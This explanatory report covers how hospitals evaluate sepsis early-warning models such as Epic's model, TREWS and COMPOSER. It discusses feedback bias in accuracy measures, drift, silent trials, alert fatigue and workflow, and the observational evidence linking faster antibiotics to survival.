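- There is one treatment, which a patient either receives or does not, and one yes-or-no outcome.
- One yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups.
- Before the model, either everyone received the treatment or nobody did.
- Afterwards, a threshold on the model's prediction gives treatment to one group and not to the other.
- The sizes of the two groups do not change.

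Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUROC must come from that group. The policy harms the group if it withdraws a treatment that was helping or adds one that does damage. An evaluator who knows the old policy and the direction of the change in AUROC can then work out whether the model did harm:

| Before the model | With the model | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
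|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat nobody | Treat only those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat nobody | Treat only those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The result does not depend on how accurate the model was on past data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments over a range of treatment effects, keeping only settings where the treatment helped on average. Even without extreme assumptions, some models were still harmful while their AUROC stayed stable or rose. In some settings the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

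A sepsis alert is closest to the last row of the table because it adds early treatment for patients at high risk. A fall in AUROC could therefore mean that patients are benefiting, while a rise could mean that some are being harmed. For instance, an alert might lead staff to take cultures from a patient with heart failure and give antibiotics and two litres of fluid. If the fluid worsens the patient's breathing, the low oxygen counts as organ dysfunction, and the evaluation records a correct prediction of sepsis.

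Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a model's benefit to patients might explain its low measured accuracy in cases such as the 2021 Michigan evaluation of version 1. This is possible, but other evidence makes it unlikely to be the main reason. Version 1 also ran silently at the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues, so nobody could act on its scores, yet its AUROC at one of them was almost as low as in Michigan.

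The assumptions also do not hold in hospitals, where clinicians treat many patients for sepsis before any alert and a model's score depends on many features rather than one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. They suggest using the table to look for harm after a hospital has launched a model without proper evaluation, but do not recommend it for judging new models.

Their second result concerns calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated on past data and remains so after it starts to guide treatment, it has had no useful effect on the outcome it predicts. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, and 30% of similar patients had the outcome before the model was in use. If staff now treat the group differently and the treatment works, perhaps 20% will have the outcome, and the prediction will be too high.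 If 30% still have the outcome, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference.

For sepsis models, this result concerns only the outcome the model predicts, which is sepsis, whereas hospitals mainly want to prevent deaths. An alert could save some patients whose organs are already failing by getting them treated earlier, without changing the number of sepsis cases or the model's calibration. When a model uses many features, benefit to some patients could also cancel out harm to others with the same score. As with the PPV, prevented cases and added labels can offset each other.

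### Feedback and ordinary drift

A model's accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to its alerts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes external shifts, such as an ageing population, from shifts the model causes through the decisions people make with it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists the usual external causes, which are changes over time in patients, standards of care, and methods of measuring and recording.

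*Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, which covered 114 US hospitals, found that lactate testing rose immediately when SEP-1 took effect in late 2015, but deaths did not fall. A model that used lactate results would have received different data from one quarter to the next, whether or not anyone could see its alerts.

Drift can be as severe as anything in Ansari and colleagues' simulation. In *The silent trial*, the AUROC of a model for detecting kidney obstruction in infants fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 when researchers ran it on new patients. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so feedback could not have caused the drop. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

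A hospital needs to know whether it is seeing drift or the effect of its own alerts, because the usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. If alerts have been preventing sepsis, the retrained model will assign lower risk to the patients it used to flag. It may then stop flagging them, staff may stop treating them early, and the sepsis will return.

Unflagged patients offer a partial check for drift. If the model affects care only through its alerts, launching it should not change how often these patients develop sepsis. In the example of 10,000 patients, 100 of the 9,000 unflagged patients (1.1%) develop sepsis before launch, and the same proportion do afterward. A rise to 2% would suggest drift, but it could also mean that staff had started to pay less attention to unflagged patients, in which case the assumption would be false.

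### Running the model silently

The simplest way to avoid feedback is to run the model in silent mode, so that staff cannot respond to its scores. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke University's innovation institute makes this a standard step before launch. But *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that researchers have given this stage less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, argues in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that they should become mandatory.

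Silent mode can show how accurate the model is under the hospital's current care and how its timing compares with that of clinicians who have not seen its alerts. It cannot show how staff would respond to the alerts or whether patients would do better. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis nobody suspects, the alert is still wrongly labelled a false alarm.

A silent trial keeps the effects of alerts out of its data only if no similar alert is running at the same time. If an old model is still alerting staff while a hospital silently tests a new one, the old model's alerts affect the data used to judge the new one. Wong and colleagues thought the ideal design would be to run both of Epic's versions silently, but the four health systems relied on the alerts for clinical care and could not turn them off. A silent trial's results also become less reliable after launch, as patients and practice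 change.

### Untreated patients and withheld alerts

After launch, evaluators could try to avoid the effect of treatment on outcomes by looking only at untreated patients. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains that this replaces one bias with another, because staff do not choose whom to treat at random. Suppose staff treat 600 of 1,000 flagged patients, including 250 of the 300 who would develop sepsis without treatment. Only 50 of the 400 untreated patients develop it, so the alert's positive predictive value appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%.

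Researchers can sometimes correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. The method requires that some similar patients are treated and others are not. If a hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, it has no untreated patients above that score to weight. Staff use their own judgement when they respond to sepsis alerts, so some flagged patients go untreated, but often for reasons missing from the record.

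An evaluation restricted to patients who received no antibiotics would find no sepsis, because the Sepsis-3 and ASE definitions both require antibiotics. Evaluators would need to use an outcome that does not depend on treatment, or have physicians judge each case.

Withholding alerts at random solves the selection problem. If the system hides alerts for a random tenth of patients, those patients should resemble the rest, and their outcomes show how accurate the model is when its alerts don't affect care. Yang and colleagues similarly ask evaluators measuring early warning either to show that the model did not affect care or to keep a comparison group whose alerts nobody saw.

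Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts becomes ethically difficult once clinicians depend on them, because patients without alerts may receive less attention. This objection is strongest when good evidence shows that the alerts help. Without such evidence, the patients whose alerts are withheld could serve as one arm of a trial.

### Using both arms of a trial

A withheld group is usually small, so its AUROC is based on few cases and is imprecise. The patients in the other arm could add information, but their outcomes reflect the intervention. Chen and colleagues show that simply averaging the two arms' AUROCs gives a biased result. When the intervention prevents the outcome, averaging underrates a model that gives its highest scores to the patients whom the intervention helps most, so a hospital can end up choosing the worse of two models.

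Their alternative, nuisance parameter weighting, adjusts the treated patients in two ways:

1. It uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's chance of having the outcome without the intervention. A patient with a 30% chance then counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a non-case.
2. It starts from what actually happened to the treated patients and corrects this using an estimate of how much the intervention changed the risk for patients like them.

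The method averages the two resulting AUROCs, then combines that average with the control group's AUROC, weighting each by the share of patients assigned to its arm.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive check-in phone calls or not. They wanted to know whether Epic's model predicted readmission better than LACE, an older index. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would have needed more than 1,000 patients using the control group alone, but only about 200 with weighting.

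They also simulated a trial using 15,806 records of urinary infections. Laboratory tests had shown whether each infection resisted either of two antibiotics, so they could check each method's ranking of 31 models against the true ranking. In samples of up to 1,000 patients, weighting ranked the models better than using the control group alone, while simple averaging did worse.

In a trial that randomly withheld sepsis alerts, the method could in principle correct for both prevented cases and added labels, because the alerts caused both. But it requires such a trial, as well as good estimates of each patient's risk and of the intervention's effect. It estimates the model's accuracy but does not show whether the alerts helped.

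### Correcting for the alert without a trial

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction for hospitals that have no randomised group. It separates the effect of the alerts on treatment from the effect of treatment on the outcome. For PPV, the correction is:

PPV without the alerts' influence = measured PPV − (effect of the model on the outcome rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

The effect of the model is the difference between two products:

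(effect of treatment × share treated after launch) − (effect of treatment × share treated before launch)

The full version allows the effect of treatment to differ between the two periods. In the example of 10,000 patients, the model flags 10% and the measured PPV is 20%. Suppose the share of patients treated rises from 5% to 9%, and treatment lowers the risk of sepsis by 25 percentage points. The model has reduced the overall sepsis rate by one percentage point (0.25 × 0.04). Dividing by the 10% flagged gives ten percentage points, and adding these to the measured 20% brings the PPV back to 30%.

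Ansari and colleagues tested their formulas on a million simulated patients under 100 simulated clinicians. When the alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the measured PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, even when another new test or guideline was also increasing treatment.

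Everything depends on the estimated effect of treatment. The table uses the same example, in which the true effect is a reduction of 25 points:

| Estimated effect of treatment on the risk of sepsis | Corrected PPV |
|---|---|
| 35 points lower | 34% |
| 25 points lower | 30% |
| No effect | 20% |
| 10 points higher | 16% |

The problem in the last row could realistically occur with sepsis. Doctors give antibiotics to the patients who look sickest, so in ordinary records antibiotics can appear to raise the risk. If the analysis does not fully account for how ill the patients looked, the correction makes the PPV less accurate. The simulations did not test this problem, because the simulated clinicians did not use information that only they could see.

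The method also assumes that each patient receives a single prediction and that the model affects care only through its alerts. But sepsis models score each patient many times, and some staff may watch scores too low to trigger an alert. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) concludes that models that make repeated predictions remain difficult to evaluate without assuming that the estimated treatment effects are correct.

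Another approach, regression discontinuity, compares patients whose scores peak just below the alert threshold with those whose scores peak just above it. If the threshold is 35, patients who peak at 34 and 36 should be much alike, but only the second group sets off an alert, so a difference in their outcomes is evidence of what the alert did. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold and does not measure the model's overall accuracy. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adds that the standard version fails if the model updates itself using earlier patients' data, because one patient's treatment then affects the next patient's score.

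Any such estimate applies to the alert as a particular hospital uses it. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) argues that researchers must specify the whole sequence from the model's output, through the clinician's decision and the treatment, to the outcome. Two hospitals with the same model and threshold can get different effects because staff at one act on more of the alerts.

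## How staff respond to alerts

An accurate alert helps patients only if staff act on it, so any evaluation of a live system tests both the model and the workflow. The workflow includes who receives the alert, how it appears, what recipients should do next and whether they have time to do it.

### From alert to antibiotics

The fullest record of what happens after an alert comes from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins early-warning system. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed its alerts at five hospitals between 2018 and 2020. Nature Medicine published the work in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*. Two of the researchers and the university are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, which sells the system's successor.

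TREWS places an icon beside the patient's name in the record. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can click on it, see the reasons for the alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis at that moment. They are not required to reply. The table covers all hospital stays that met the team's definition of sepsis.

| Stage | Stays with sepsis | Share of all sepsis stays |
|---|---|---|
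| All stays with sepsis | 9,805 | 100% |
| TREWS flagged the patient | 8,033 | 82% |
| A clinician replied within three hours | 5,943 | 61% |
| The clinician agreed that it was sepsis | 4,311 | 44% |

The model missed 1,772 patients. For another 2,090, nobody replied to the alert within three hours, although some clinicians may have acted without recording it in the tool. For 1,632 more, a clinician replied that the patient did not have sepsis.

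Agreement also doesn't guarantee earlier treatment. Only 3,775 of the flagged patients with sepsis had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared and then received antibiotics within 24 hours. The rest already had an order, received no antibiotics in that time, or were flagged before staff assigned them an emergency bed.

An alert can arrive in time without speeding up treatment. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* describes an alert built on Epic's software. The alert appeared before the first antibiotic order in 78% of 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis, but it did not shorten the time to that order.

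### Alert burden

Alert burden is the work that alerts create, which depends on how many arrive and how long each takes to assess. Alert fatigue is a decline in the attention staff give each alert. A ward can have a heavy burden without fatigue if staff still assess every alert carefully, though this leaves them less time for other patients.

For version 2 of Epic's model, the prediction-level results from Wong and colleagues amount to 24 to 69 alerts per true case at a four-hour horizon, 21 to 35 at 12 hours and 4 to 8 over the rest of the stay. If each assessment took a nurse five minutes, 21 to 35 alerts would take about two to three hours per true case. Silencing repeat alerts would reduce this work.

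The number of alerts per true case does not show how often any one person is interrupted. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that the COMPOSER model produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, at two emergency departments in San Diego. A nurse who sees so few alerts can tolerate a high proportion of false ones.

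The number of alerts can also rise suddenly. According to Fierce Healthcare, daily alerts from Epic's model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals in the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first COVID-19 wave needed transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who really were deteriorating.

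### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers often infer alert fatigue from override rates, the share of alerts that staff close without following, but staff are right to override useless alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A clinician there could have paid full attention to every alert and still overridden nine in ten.

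A better test is whether staff respond less to equally useful alerts when they receive more of them. The 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. The alerts were not specifically about sepsis, and the study relied partly on nurses' own reports.

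The TREWS data provide a more direct measurement for sepsis. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were 6% less likely to reply within three hours if their unit had received more alerts than usual in the previous day. That would reduce a response rate of 80% to about 75%. A higher share of false alarms on busy days cannot explain the result, because they looked only at patients who had sepsis. The effect is small, but as few as three alerts in a day counted as many if that was above the unit's median, so the result does not show how staff would respond to 20 a shift.

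In San Diego, nurses closed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts without acknowledging them, and their responses stayed consistent for five months. This is encouraging, but each nurse received so few alerts that it is a weak test of alert fatigue.

Opinion surveys can also mislead, because staff who report little alert fatigue may be ignoring the alerts. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many trainee doctors find existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. But in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff told interviewers that poor alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on them.

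### Silencing repeat alerts

Many alerts are for patients whom staff have already assessed. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where 54% of 895 sepsis alerts over three months were repeats. Many hospitals therefore silence repeat alerts for some hours.

Wong and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the share that were correct remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues applied an eight-hour mute at Tufts, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

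The likely reason is that muting alerts after an early one hides later, more useful alerts. In the earlier invented example, a woman's score crossed the threshold at hour 4, fell again, and then stayed high for the two hours before sepsis began at hour 10. An eight-hour mute starting at hour 4 would last until hour 12 and hide all the high scores just before onset. Patients who will develop sepsis are more likely than others to have had an early alert, so muting removes more of their later alerts. Tuttle and colleagues call this informative suppression and offer it as a probable explanation, but they did not test it separately.

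The explanation is plausible at Tufts because high scores and sepsis were both concentrated early in the stay. Alerts muted at hour 1 would have stayed muted until hour 9, through much of the period when sepsis usually began.

Whether muting harms the patient depends on what staff did after the first alert. The hidden alerts might have added nothing if the nurse at hour 4 started closer monitoring or called a doctor. But if she decided that the patient was well, the mute would hide later evidence that the patient no longer was. The AUROC does not distinguish between these cases. A hospital could reduce the risk by allowing a new alert during the mute if the score rises well above its earlier peak.

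### Who receives the alert

A pop-up can reach the doctor who orders treatment, but often only when that doctor opens the patient's chart. Version 1's alert worked this way in the Texas emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied. If a score crossed the threshold at 14:00 and nobody opened the chart until 15:30, the alert would appear an hour and a half late. A pop-up also interrupts whatever the person opened the chart to do, and staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* typically said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment.

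TREWS uses an icon to avoid interrupting staff, though they can overlook it. In Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, Karin Molander, an emergency physician who did not work on TREWS, describes it as a reminder in the corner of the screen. She says that false alerts from other systems are so common that clinicians turn them off without acknowledging them.

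San Diego sent COMPOSER's alerts to nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may be looking after 15 to 20 patients. Nurses decide whether to involve the doctor, and in more than half of cases they replied that they would do so immediately. This spares doctors some false alarms, but a patient with sepsis may not benefit from the alert if the nurse doesn't suspect infection.

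Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical illness scores, the statistical model used by Boussina and colleagues gives 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses call doctors about patients who look infected, and those patients would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway. The same model implies only a slightly longer time, about 8.5 hours, when the nurse replied that tests or treatment were already in progress, which means staff had begun to act before the nurse answered the alert.

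Some hospitals also notify a pharmacist, who can remind the doctor and help prepare the antibiotic. The discussion of trials below includes a randomised trial of this arrangement in an emergency department.

In Duke's Sepsis Watch, a central team of rapid-response nurses reviews the patients the model flags and phones the emergency doctor about those who may need treatment. Bedside staff receive fewer false alarms, but the team's size limits how many patients it can review. Henry and colleagues argue that dedicated staff can ensure that someone responds, but that this approach is hard to extend to many conditions at once.

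*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined the use of sepsis huddles in two children's emergency departments. An alert interrupted the nurse when the score crossed the threshold, and clinicians then called a huddle. The study compared visits before and after the system went live:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
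| Sepsis cases | 741 | 1,114 |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days, among sepsis cases | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

The first dose of intravenous fluid also came 16.7 minutes sooner, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for faster antibiotics was borderline, with a margin of error from 19 minutes faster to almost no change. The fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The share of visits labelled as sepsis also rose by about a fifth, which could have brought milder cases into the second group. Because the alert and the huddle were introduced together, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of having a team at the bedside.

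### What predicted a response to TREWS

Clinicians replied to 53% of all TREWS alerts within one hour, 73% within three hours, and 89% eventually. Henry and colleagues contrast these rates with those of earlier systems for various conditions, whose users typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. The comparison is rough because users of those systems had to respond in different ways.

Clinicians agreed with 38% of the alerts they answered, which Henry and colleagues present as a sign of accuracy. However, only about half of the 10,644 alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients who met the study's definition of sepsis. The definition may have missed some real cases, or clinicians may have accepted false alarms and treated patients unnecessarily. Henry and colleagues say they could not measure overprescription of antibiotics.

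The next table shows which factors predicted clinicians' behaviour when the patient did have sepsis, each adjusted for the others. The last column covers patients who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, usually at least four days.

| Factor | Reply within three hours | Dismissal of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department clinician | 22% more likely | 53% less likely |
| Clinician had answered another alert in the past 30 days | 22% more likely | 34% less likely |
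| Patient over 70 | 6% more likely | 31% less likely |
| At most one of three typical signs | No clear difference | 28% more likely |
| Acute illness more severe than the median | No clear difference | 46% more likely |
| Alert between 15:00 and 23:00 | No clear difference | 20% more likely |

(The three signs are a raised lactate, an abnormal white cell count and an abnormal temperature.)

Clinicians who like the tool are more likely both to have used it recently and to use it again, so the results for experience do not prove that practice makes people more responsive.

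The dismissals are more worrying. Among patients who received a substantial course of antibiotics and whose clinician replied in time, clinicians dismissed 712 of 2,463 alerts (29%). They dismissed alerts more often when the typical signs were absent, and staff are most likely to miss sepsis in these patients without help. Some of the dismissals may have been correct when clinicians made them, because the question in TREWS was whether the patient had sepsis now. That question is poorly suited to an alert meant to warn of sepsis before it develops.

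When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they dismissed it or did not reply. This difference does not measure the effect of the alert, because a doctor who believes a patient has sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics, and might have ordered them just as soon without it. The lower death rate after prompt confirmation, which a later section covers, has the same problem.

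### When staff cannot check everyone

Even attentive staff have limited time. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In it, an alert makes staff more likely to check a patient but does not guarantee it, which the team calls noisy compliance. Staff can also make only a fixed number of checks per shift. The expected number of requests for a check is:

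requests = *N* × (*p* + *d* × *f*)

Here *N* is the number of patients, *p* the chance that a patient without an alert is put forward for a check, *d* the amount an alert adds to that chance, and *f* the share of patients flagged. If requests exceed the available checks, the basic version of the model selects among them at random.

The team's example has 100 patients and time for 20 checks. The chance of a request is 10% without an alert and 60% with one. To keep the arithmetic simple, patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. The last column is calculated from these assumptions.

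| Patients flagged | Requests for flagged patients | Requests for other patients | Checks made | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 18 | 7 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 24 | 6 | 20 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10 patients leaves staff time for five more checks, and flagging 20 fills their time exactly. Flagging 30 creates more requests than staff can meet, but it finds slightly more cases because flagged patients are checked in place of lower-risk ones. At 40, the gain disappears because the additional flagged patients are at lower risk. The best policy is to flag the larger of two groups, the one that just fills the staff's time or the one that yields the most true cases per check.

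Chan and colleagues applied the model to records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering using an Epic score to trigger alerts. They call the score version 2 but cite the 2021 Michigan study of version 1. They simulated a physician assistant responsible for 200 patients in an eight-hour shift. With the same 10% and 60% chances, other staff would request about 20 checks per shift even without alerts, so an assistant with time for only 20 would have no time left to check patients flagged by the score.

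In these simulations, always flagging the top 20% or 40% of scores found up to 40% fewer cases than adjusting the threshold to the staff's capacity. Epic's model had a higher AUROC (0.826) than one the team trained on the hospitals' own records (0.806). But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the team's model found 13% more cases on average, and up to 23% more.

This can happen because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a busy assistant acts only on the highest scores. Epic's model ranked patients better overall, but the local model had more true cases among its highest-scoring patients. Chan and colleagues propose Operational AUC, which counts only the thresholds that a hospital would use given its staffing. At low capacity, the local model correctly scored higher on this measure, with 0.39 against 0.34 for Epic's.

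The case study is a simulation, and the 10% and 60% figures came from consulting a clinician rather than from observing staff. Real staff also tend to check sicker patients more often without an alert. In the team's extended model, this reduces crowding out by low-risk patients and favours flagging fewer people. Another simplification is that the chance of a response stays the same however many alerts staff receive. If attention falls as alerts increase, as it appears to do slightly in the TREWS data, flagging more patients would be less useful than the model predicts.

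### Telling a model failure from a workflow failure

A study that finds no benefit may reflect a poor model, a poor workflow or too few staff. In an invented example, three hospitals each have 100 patients with sepsis, and at each one the alerts lead to earlier treatment for only five:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before staff suspected sepsis | 8 | 40 | 40 |
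| Someone answered the alert | 7 | 8 | 36 |
| Someone checked the patient within an hour | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Treated sooner as a result | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At Hospital A, the model produces few useful alerts but staff act on most of them, so the hospital needs a better model. At Hospital B, alerts go unanswered, so the hospital might change who receives them or how they appear. At Hospital C, staff answer the alerts but cannot reach patients in time, so the hospital needs more staff or an alert threshold that its current staff can handle. A study that counted only deaths could give the same null result at all three. To distinguish these problems, evaluators need the times of the alert, the reply, the bedside check, the treatment order and the first dose.

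If a model produces many false alarms, staff may learn to dismiss its alerts. The low response rate will then look like a workflow problem, even though the false alarms contributed to it. Evaluators can help reveal this by checking whether staff respond less often to true cases in the months after launch.

Favourable results are just as hard to transfer. Before TREWS went live at each Johns Hopkins hospital, educators met clinicians and recruited local champions, and the team set the threshold to reach 80% sensitivity on that hospital's past data. A pilot followed, and weekly emails then reported how staff were using the alerts. A hospital that installed the same software without this support would be testing a different intervention. Clinicians' previous experience may also matter. At one community hospital described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a rule-based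 pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two SIRS criteria and one criterion for organ dysfunction. Staff there may have been more willing to use TREWS because they were relieved to lose the pop-up.

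## Whether faster treatment means fewer deaths

Many evaluations of sepsis alerts report only process measures, such as the time to antibiotics or the share of patients who receive a full set of treatments on time. These measures are easier to study than deaths because most patients with sepsis have a recorded treatment time and only a minority die. Even if patients receive antibiotics half an hour sooner, evaluators need separate evidence that the alert saves lives.

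### When treatment time can stand in for survival

Time to antibiotics can substitute for survival only under four conditions:

1. Earlier treatment itself prevents deaths. It isn't enough that patients treated earlier die less often, since they may differ in other ways.
2. The alert saves enough time, in the patients who benefit, to change the number of deaths.
3. The alert has no other large effect on survival, such as harm from unnecessary treatment.
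4. The times come from comparable patients. If alerts add mild cases to the sepsis count, the average time can change even though nobody received treatment sooner.

In a British trial, death rates differed between two groups of patients who were almost equally likely to receive antibiotics early. Todd, Euden and colleagues (2026), in *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care*, randomly assigned emergency patients with suspected sepsis to usual care or to a rapid blood test for procalcitonin, which rises in bacterial infection. Clinicians could combine the result with NEWS2, the current National Early Warning Score. The team hoped to reduce antibiotic use without increasing deaths. Within three hours, 48.4% of patients with the test and 48.2% of those without it received intravenous antibiotics. Deaths within 28 days were 13.6% with the test and 16.6% without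 it.

An evaluation that measured only antibiotic timing would have found no effect. The team could not explain the fall in deaths, and its main analysis left out 29% of the randomised patients, mostly because they did not consent or had missing data. The result needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that a diagnostic tool affects survival only through faster antibiotics.

### Where the 4% per hour comes from

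The best-known evidence that delayed treatment increases deaths comes from New York, which has required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols since 2013. In *Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis*, Seymour, Gesten and colleagues (2017) analysed 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death in hospital (margin of error 3% to 6%), after adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity. The increase was also 4% for each additional hour taken to complete a three-part bundle of blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics.

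This 4% rise is in the odds of death, which are deaths divided by survivors, though people often quote it as a rise in risk. In New York 22.8% of patients died, so the odds were 0.295. Raising them by 4% gives 0.307, which corresponds to a risk of 23.5%. An hour's delay therefore adds about 0.7 percentage points to the risk of death. For a patient whose risk is 5%, the same increase in odds adds only 0.2 points.

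The main analysis in this study measured delay from the start of the sepsis protocol, when staff already suspected sepsis. An alert is supposed to shorten the period before that. The team found a similar association when it counted from arrival in the emergency department, which includes that earlier period. But the study excluded patients whose protocol began elsewhere in the hospital, so it provides little evidence about sepsis that develops on a ward.

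Each hour's delay in drawing a blood culture was also associated with 4% higher odds of death, although the culture itself does not treat sepsis. This makes it harder to read the link between faster treatment and survival as purely causal. The association probably arose because staff had to take cultures before giving antibiotics, so the two delays were correlated, and because prompt cultures are a sign of prompt care in general. Seymour and colleagues found no clear link between delays in giving fluids and death.

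### Septic shock and milder sepsis

The harm from delaying treatment appears to depend heavily on how ill the patient is. Pak, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, studied 104,248 adults with suspected infection at five hospitals. They repeated the analysis with different adjustments and different limits on the delays they included, and they analyzed shock and milder sepsis both together and separately. These choices changed the size of the association between delay and death, and even its direction.

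A newer study of 99,667 hospital stays, reported in HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026), grouped patients by a version of NEWS2 that adds laboratory results. The table shows how the odds of death changed with each hour of delay, using Pak and colleagues' fully adjusted results for patients treated within six hours.

| Source | Patients | Odds of death per hour of delay |
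|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues | Septic shock | 7% higher (4% to 11% higher) |
| | Sepsis without shock | 3% higher (2% lower to 9% higher) |
| | Suspected infection only | 1% lower (6% lower to 5% higher) |
| HealthDay | Shock | 15% higher |
| | Score of 7 or more, no shock | 5% higher |
| | Score below 7 | No association |

Patients in shock seem to be harmed most by delay, but staff are least likely to need software to notice them. An alert may be more useful for patients with high scores who are not yet in shock. For them, the newer study found that each hour of delay was associated with a 0.4 percentage point increase in mortality. If that link is causal, bringing treatment forward by two hours would prevent one death for every 125 such patients. At a PPV of 19%, staff would have to assess about 660 flagged patients to prevent that one death, assuming every correct alert saves the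 full two hours.

### How confounding can exaggerate or hide an effect

All these studies are observational. Nobody assigned patients to early or late antibiotics, so the two groups differ in ways that also affect survival. In sepsis, this confounding can make early treatment look either more or less effective than it is.

Comparing death rates between patients treated early and late can hide a benefit because staff treat the sickest patients first. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* reported that, in 24 Norwegian emergency departments, 13.6% of patients treated within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those treated between two and three hours after admission. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen even if early treatment works. Suppose it cuts the death rate from 30% to 25% in shock and from 5% to 4% in milder sepsis. Staff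 treat 80 of 100 patients with shock early, but only 20 of 100 with milder sepsis. About 21% of the early group and 10% of the late group die, so early treatment appears to double the death rate.

Confounding can also exaggerate a benefit. Old or frail patients may have sepsis without a fever, so staff recognise it late, and these patients are more likely to die however quickly they receive antibiotics. An overcrowded department may be slow with other care as well as antibiotics. In a large cohort described in Healio's *Patients with metastatic cancer, shock benefit from earlier sepsis antibiotics* (2024), patients treated within three hours were more likely than those treated later to be in shock (15.1% against 10.2%), which could hide a benefit, but less likely to have failing kidneys (45.5% against 56.6%), which could exaggerate one.

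Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure. Seymour and colleagues also calculated how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain their result. The unmeasured factor would have to be twice as common among patients whose bundle came an hour later, and raise the odds of death by more than 35%. A vague presentation could plausibly raise the odds that much, but it is less obvious that it would be twice as common among patients treated an hour later.

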